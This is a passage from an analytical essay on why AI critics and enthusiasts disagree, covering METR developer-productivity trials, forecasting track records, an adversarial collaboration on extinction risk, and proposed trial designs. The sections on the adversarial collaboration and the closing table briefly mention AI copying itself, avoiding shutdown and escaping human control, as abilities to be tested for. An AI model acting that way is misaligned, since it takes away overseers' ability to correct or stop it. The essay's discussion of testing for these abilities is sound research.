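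Trials could help with this part of the disagreement because they measure time. The results might show that both groups are right, since Anthropic's staff program far more than the average American. But they also work for a company whose value depends on the higher figures.

Among both the American adults and the Anthropic employees surveyed, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect more unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found that the link was about equally strong in the two groups. So the groups seem to disagree about how capable AI will become rather than about what capable AI would do to jobs. That is encouraging, because by 2030 everyone will be able to see who was right about AI's capabilities. But the surveys compare the two sides of the debate only roughly, since few of the American adults would call AI useless and working at Anthropic doesn't make someone a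 believer in catastrophe.

### How METR's numbers changed in the retelling

METR's February 2026 update is easy to misquote, partly because of its wording. It reported "a speedup of -18%" for the ten developers who had returned from METR's first trial, meaning that their tasks took 18% less time with AI. Read literally, a negative speedup is a slowdown. Because the first trial had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, this misreading looks like a replication of that result.

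Others made the opposite mistake, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns of posts claiming that new research had shown an 18% productivity boost. The 18% came from only ten people, and METR called its own data unreliable. The posts also mistook a cut in time per task for a rise in productivity. Someone who needs 18% less time per task can finish 22% more tasks in the same time.

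Bowley slightly overcorrects. He writes that developers now rely on AI so much that they won't work without it, but METR thought the selection effects involved a minority of developers and tasks.

People also still cite the original 19%. In February 2026, Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, criticized an enthusiast for citing METR's time-horizon chart but leaving out METR's finding that coders can feel faster while being slower. The complaint was fair, but Marcus did not mention that the finding was based on tools about a year old. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) similarly criticizes Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who calls AI a bubble, for supporting his case with studies from 2024 and 2025 of much weaker AI.

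In early 2025, 16 developers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew very well. That summary is fair and only one clause longer than the misleading ones. Quoting studies this accurately would correct many casual readers' misunderstandings, but it would do little to resolve the disagreement between Marcus and METR's staff, who already know the studies.

### Sellers, critics and threatened experts

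Each side can point to the other's motives. Matt Shumer, the enthusiast Marcus was answering, runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, as *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* points out. Zitron's newsletter reportedly has 80,000 subscribers, who presumably expect him to be skeptical about AI's progress.

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu quotes the writer Michał Zalewski's theory of how critics become entrenched. In this theory, critics attract followers with positions that "leave no room for doubt", the attention encourages them to take stronger ones, and eventually the opinion becomes a personal brand that is hard to change. The theory applies equally well to enthusiasts. But moderate views can attract readers too. Luu guesses that Willison, who both uses and criticises AI, has a larger audience among programmers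 than Zitron does.

In *The Structure of Engineering Revolutions*, Allsopp (2026) offers a non-financial explanation for programmers' resistance. He borrows it from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who argued that science sometimes replaces its basic assumptions wholesale. The most accomplished people resist such a change because their expertise rests on the old assumptions. Allsopp's main example is a technique in which an agent repeatedly receives the same prompt, along with its previous output, until the software passes its tests. Nobody reviews the code, and an engineer who has spent 20 years learning to write readable code and review other people's would expect this to fail.

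This explanation would fit just as well if the engineers were right, because experts also resist fads, and a history of successful revolutions leaves the fads out. Allsopp's publisher, Web Directions, runs an AI engineering conference, so he has a motive too. People can also grieve for a craft and still change their minds. Avdi, who made his name writing about the pleasures of carefully written code, describes "a grieving process" while insisting that the tools work.

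Dislike of the AI companies may do more to keep the two sides from agreeing. Willison (2026), in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, calls much of the hostility among developers justified, but thinks those who conclude that the tools are useless are risking their careers. He quotes the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who thinks programming has changed permanently, even if the companies never earn their money back and the stock market crashes. This will be hard to accept for anyone who treats the companies' finances as evidence about the tools, or who takes a useful tool as evidence that the companies are financially sound.

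### Forecasting records

People's forecasts are a better guide to their judgement than their motives are, if both sides must meet the same standard. Each forecast should have a checkable outcome and a deadline that has passed. A vague match shouldn't count as a success, and neither should a forecast that gets the direction right but misses the date.

Luu tried to judge Zitron this way. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to, and discarded predictions that were untestable or almost certain to come true. He concluded that Zitron had been wrong on nearly everything that could be checked. Zitron had said, for instance, that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company",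 and its revenue rose 22% the next year.

The audit has weaknesses, and Luu admits several. He wrote it after four hours' sleep, expects it to contain errors, and had no team to score the predictions independently. ChatGPT may have picked Zitron's most striking predictions, which were also the most likely to fail. Luu also lowered Zitron's success rate by excluding safe predictions, such as one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which came true. But the forecast that matters most here doesn't depend on the audit. The Argument quotes Zitron as writing in the summer of 2024 that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". At the time, no AI could complete tasks that take people a week.

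Dario Amodei's forecast does badly by the same standard. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, so by September at the latest. A year after that deadline, agents had written the first draft of a little over 40% of new pull requests on GitHub. Share of pull requests is not quite the same measure as share of code, but the gap from 90% is too large for that difference to explain. If he meant only his own company, Anthropic, he was probably still wrong, since its staff used Claude in 59% of their work in August 2025.

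| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zitron, summer 2024 | Generative AI can't do much more than it does now | Wrong |
| Zitron | Gemini won't reach 500 million users by the end of the year | Wrong (750 million) |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Wrong on the date, right on the direction |
| Shumer, February 2026 | AI can now create self-improving systems | Too vague to score |
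| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence within a few years | Not yet due |

Shumer's essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, reached more people than any of the studies, with over 80 million views according to its Wikipedia article. He wrote, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job". Marcus objected that Shumer gave no data for his claim that agents could write complex apps without errors, and that METR measures its horizons at a 50% success rate, which is very different from reliability. Marcus conceded that "something has changed recently" and that people could now leave agents to work with less supervision. He passed on a friend's worry that this made agents more dangerous, because people relax when a system is nearly always right. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, also accepted that AI could do long, complex tasks at record speed,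 but rejected the rest of the essay. These three critics, who have little else in common, all granted step C1 at least in part without becoming alarmed.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025, reports that three of the *AI 2027* scenario's authors had moved their median dates for "strong AGI" later. The term means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. All three medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, which many readers will have missed because of its title.

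Moving a date by two to four years in seven months suggests that the original forecasts weren't very firm. It also shows that the authors do change their minds. Some of the evidence since then supports the original forecasts. The authors' scenario had AI making algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic later that year was similar, though it measured something slightly different.

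We can't tell from lists of failed predictions which side forecasts better. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 29 claims, 12 of them made since 2016, but it includes only misses, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. More usefully, it observes that recent forecasters were too confident or set too short a deadline, but rarely had the direction wrong.

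Professional forecasters, by contrast, have underestimated AI progress. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2025 check on forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, had given an average chance of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that then happened. The tournament's AI experts had also underestimated progress. This counts against C2's opponents, but it doesn't show who is right about extinction.

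### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to see whether the two sides would converge if they talked for long enough. The participants were 11 "concerned" people, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and tried to find questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

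At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their estimates.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. One reader of the results did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Differing expectations about the next few years don't explain much either. The median pair began 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer to one of their best questions was expected to bring them only 1.2 points closer.

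The question was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A demonstration would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments, and years without one would reassure the concerned. For other evidence, the concerned looked mostly to progress in alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend), while the sceptics looked more to lethal technologies and AI systems that actually sought power. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, which include most of what productivity studies measure, would do little to change either group's views.

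The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. For the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI, such as a collapse in population or well-being, at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%. They differed widely about speed. The median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

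Only 22 people took part, and the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed strongly. Open Philanthropy, the funder, helped to recruit the concerned group. The exercise took place before coding agents were in use. None of the participants seems to have thought AI useless, so the exercise can't show how hard it would be to change the minds of people who do. Still, it is good evidence that informed people can disagree about catastrophe without disagreeing much about the near future.

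### What the rival forecasters agree on

The same pattern appeared in 2025, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen met Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. At a two-day workshop, some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint statement, which the researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted and Asterisk published.

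They agreed that AI behaves like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. If AI automates one part of research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up without exploding. They thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, that alignment is unsolved, and that a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous. All five thus accept some premises of both the dismissal view and the catastrophe view.

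The two sides disagree about what happens as the bottlenecks move. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can match top humans only by learning from use in the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will get past such obstacles, more likely than not within a decade.

A trial showing that developers are 20% or even 100% faster wouldn't help decide between the two sides, because both would have expected it. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that this is why a middle ground is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. But Narayanan and Kapoor do name results that would count against their view. In the joint statement, they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive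 self-improvement. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* adds that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. More people should make commitments like this, though someone would have to define "worked".

### Designing trials that people will join

The dismissal view's claims about speed are easier to test than anyone's predictions about 2100, but it is hard to find people who will still work without AI. Bowley doubts that anyone can now run a proper controlled experiment. METR is more hopeful, and in February 2026 it listed six alternatives to its old study design.

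The first is a shorter, more intense trial with higher pay. METR paid $50 an hour in its second trial, so a developer who valued her time at $100 an hour could lose money by submitting a task that AI would have shortened a lot. At $100 an hour, she might still find the work boring, but she would have no financial reason to withhold any task, because METR would pay for every hour, including the extra hours without AI, at the rate she values her time.

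METR's second alternative is to give everyone a fixed task, so that nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI. It has since tried this in its pilot with two Claude models, but did not include a group working without AI. The third alternative is to have each person use AI for all of their work or none of it. This also prevents people from withholding individual tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and differences in skill between the groups would make the result less precise.

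The other three can't replace a trial. Usage records are plentiful (METR mentions a figure of about 4% for Claude Code's share of GitHub commits), but people choose when to use the tool. Better questionnaires still depend on people's guesses about work they didn't do. Tests of what agents can do alone leave out the person using the tool.

None of the six studies tests D4, because a whole organisation has to change before its bottlenecks show up. A staggered rollout would test it. Suppose 60 insurers have decided to buy a new agent, and a lottery picks 20 to start in January while the other 40 wait until July. For those six months, the difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate of the agent's effect. No employee has to volunteer, and slow reviews and repairs count against the tool.

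If finished work per employee typically varies by 20% between firms for reasons other than AI, a study of 60 firms would have a confidence interval of about 11 percentage points either way and could easily miss a 10% gain. With 600 firms, the interval would be about 3.4 points either way. Companies such as Jellyfish already hold suitable records on that many firms, but nobody has yet persuaded hundreds of firms to accept a lottery. Since most software firms already use some AI, such a study would mostly compare new tools with old ones.

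### Which result would count against which claim

| Claim | Study | Result that would count against it | Is it still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are no faster (D3) | Well-paid trial on fixed tasks, timed until the work passes review | People with AI finish much sooner | Yes, though some heavy users will refuse |
| AI makes most developers several times faster | The same trial, with tasks drawn at random from real projects | The gain is well below double | Yes, if developers give up choosing the tasks |
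| Checking and repairs cancel the saving (D2) | Randomly assign changes to AI or no AI, then log all work on them for two years | Total hours stay lower with AI | Yes, but the tools will be out of date by the end |
| Organisations gain nothing (D4) | Staggered rollout across hundreds of firms | Early starters finish more work per employee | Mostly for new tools against old ones |
| The tools are improving fast at real work (C2) | Successive models do similar paid projects, and people judge the results blind | Several generations pass without improvement | Yes |
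| AI speeds up AI research (C3) | A lottery decides which research teams get a new model first, with equal chips for all | Teams with the model make no more progress | Only inside an AI company |
| AI will displace most workers (part of C4) | Payroll records linked to the date each firm adopted AI | Jobs hold up for years at heavy adopters and elsewhere in exposed occupations | Yes, where such records exist |
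| AI will escape human control (part of C4) | Repeated tests for self-copying, avoiding shutdown and similar abilities | Much stronger models keep failing to show them | Yes |
| Safeguards will come too late (C5) | Dated forecasts of dangerous abilities and of the defences against them | The defences keep arriving first | Yes, but slowly |

The studies near the top could produce an answer within months. Those at the bottom address the larger fears, and they can lower a risk estimate but never bring it to zero, because a system that has never avoided shutdown in a test might still do so later.

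Good results won't persuade people who can explain them away afterwards. Critics and enthusiasts could prevent this by agreeing on the tasks, the tools and the measure before a trial starts, and by each publishing their predictions. Taylor Lunt did something similar on his own in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He thinks the timeline in *AI 2027* is far too fast, and realised that he couldn't fairly claim vindication at Christmas 2027 unless he had put his own predictions on record.

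Forecasters can then score themselves with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose a critic gives a 10% chance that people with AI will finish at least a quarter sooner, and an enthusiast gives 90%. If people with AI do finish that much sooner, the critic scores 0.81 and the enthusiast 0.01, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Because one such result could be luck, the gap would be hard to dismiss only if it held up over many forecasts, say twenty.

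Whether respected critics and enthusiasts take part in a study could matter as much as its design. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative questions for both groups in its study was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. So if a sceptic helped design a trial and publicly lost a bet on the result, her loss might persuade other sceptics more than the trial itself.
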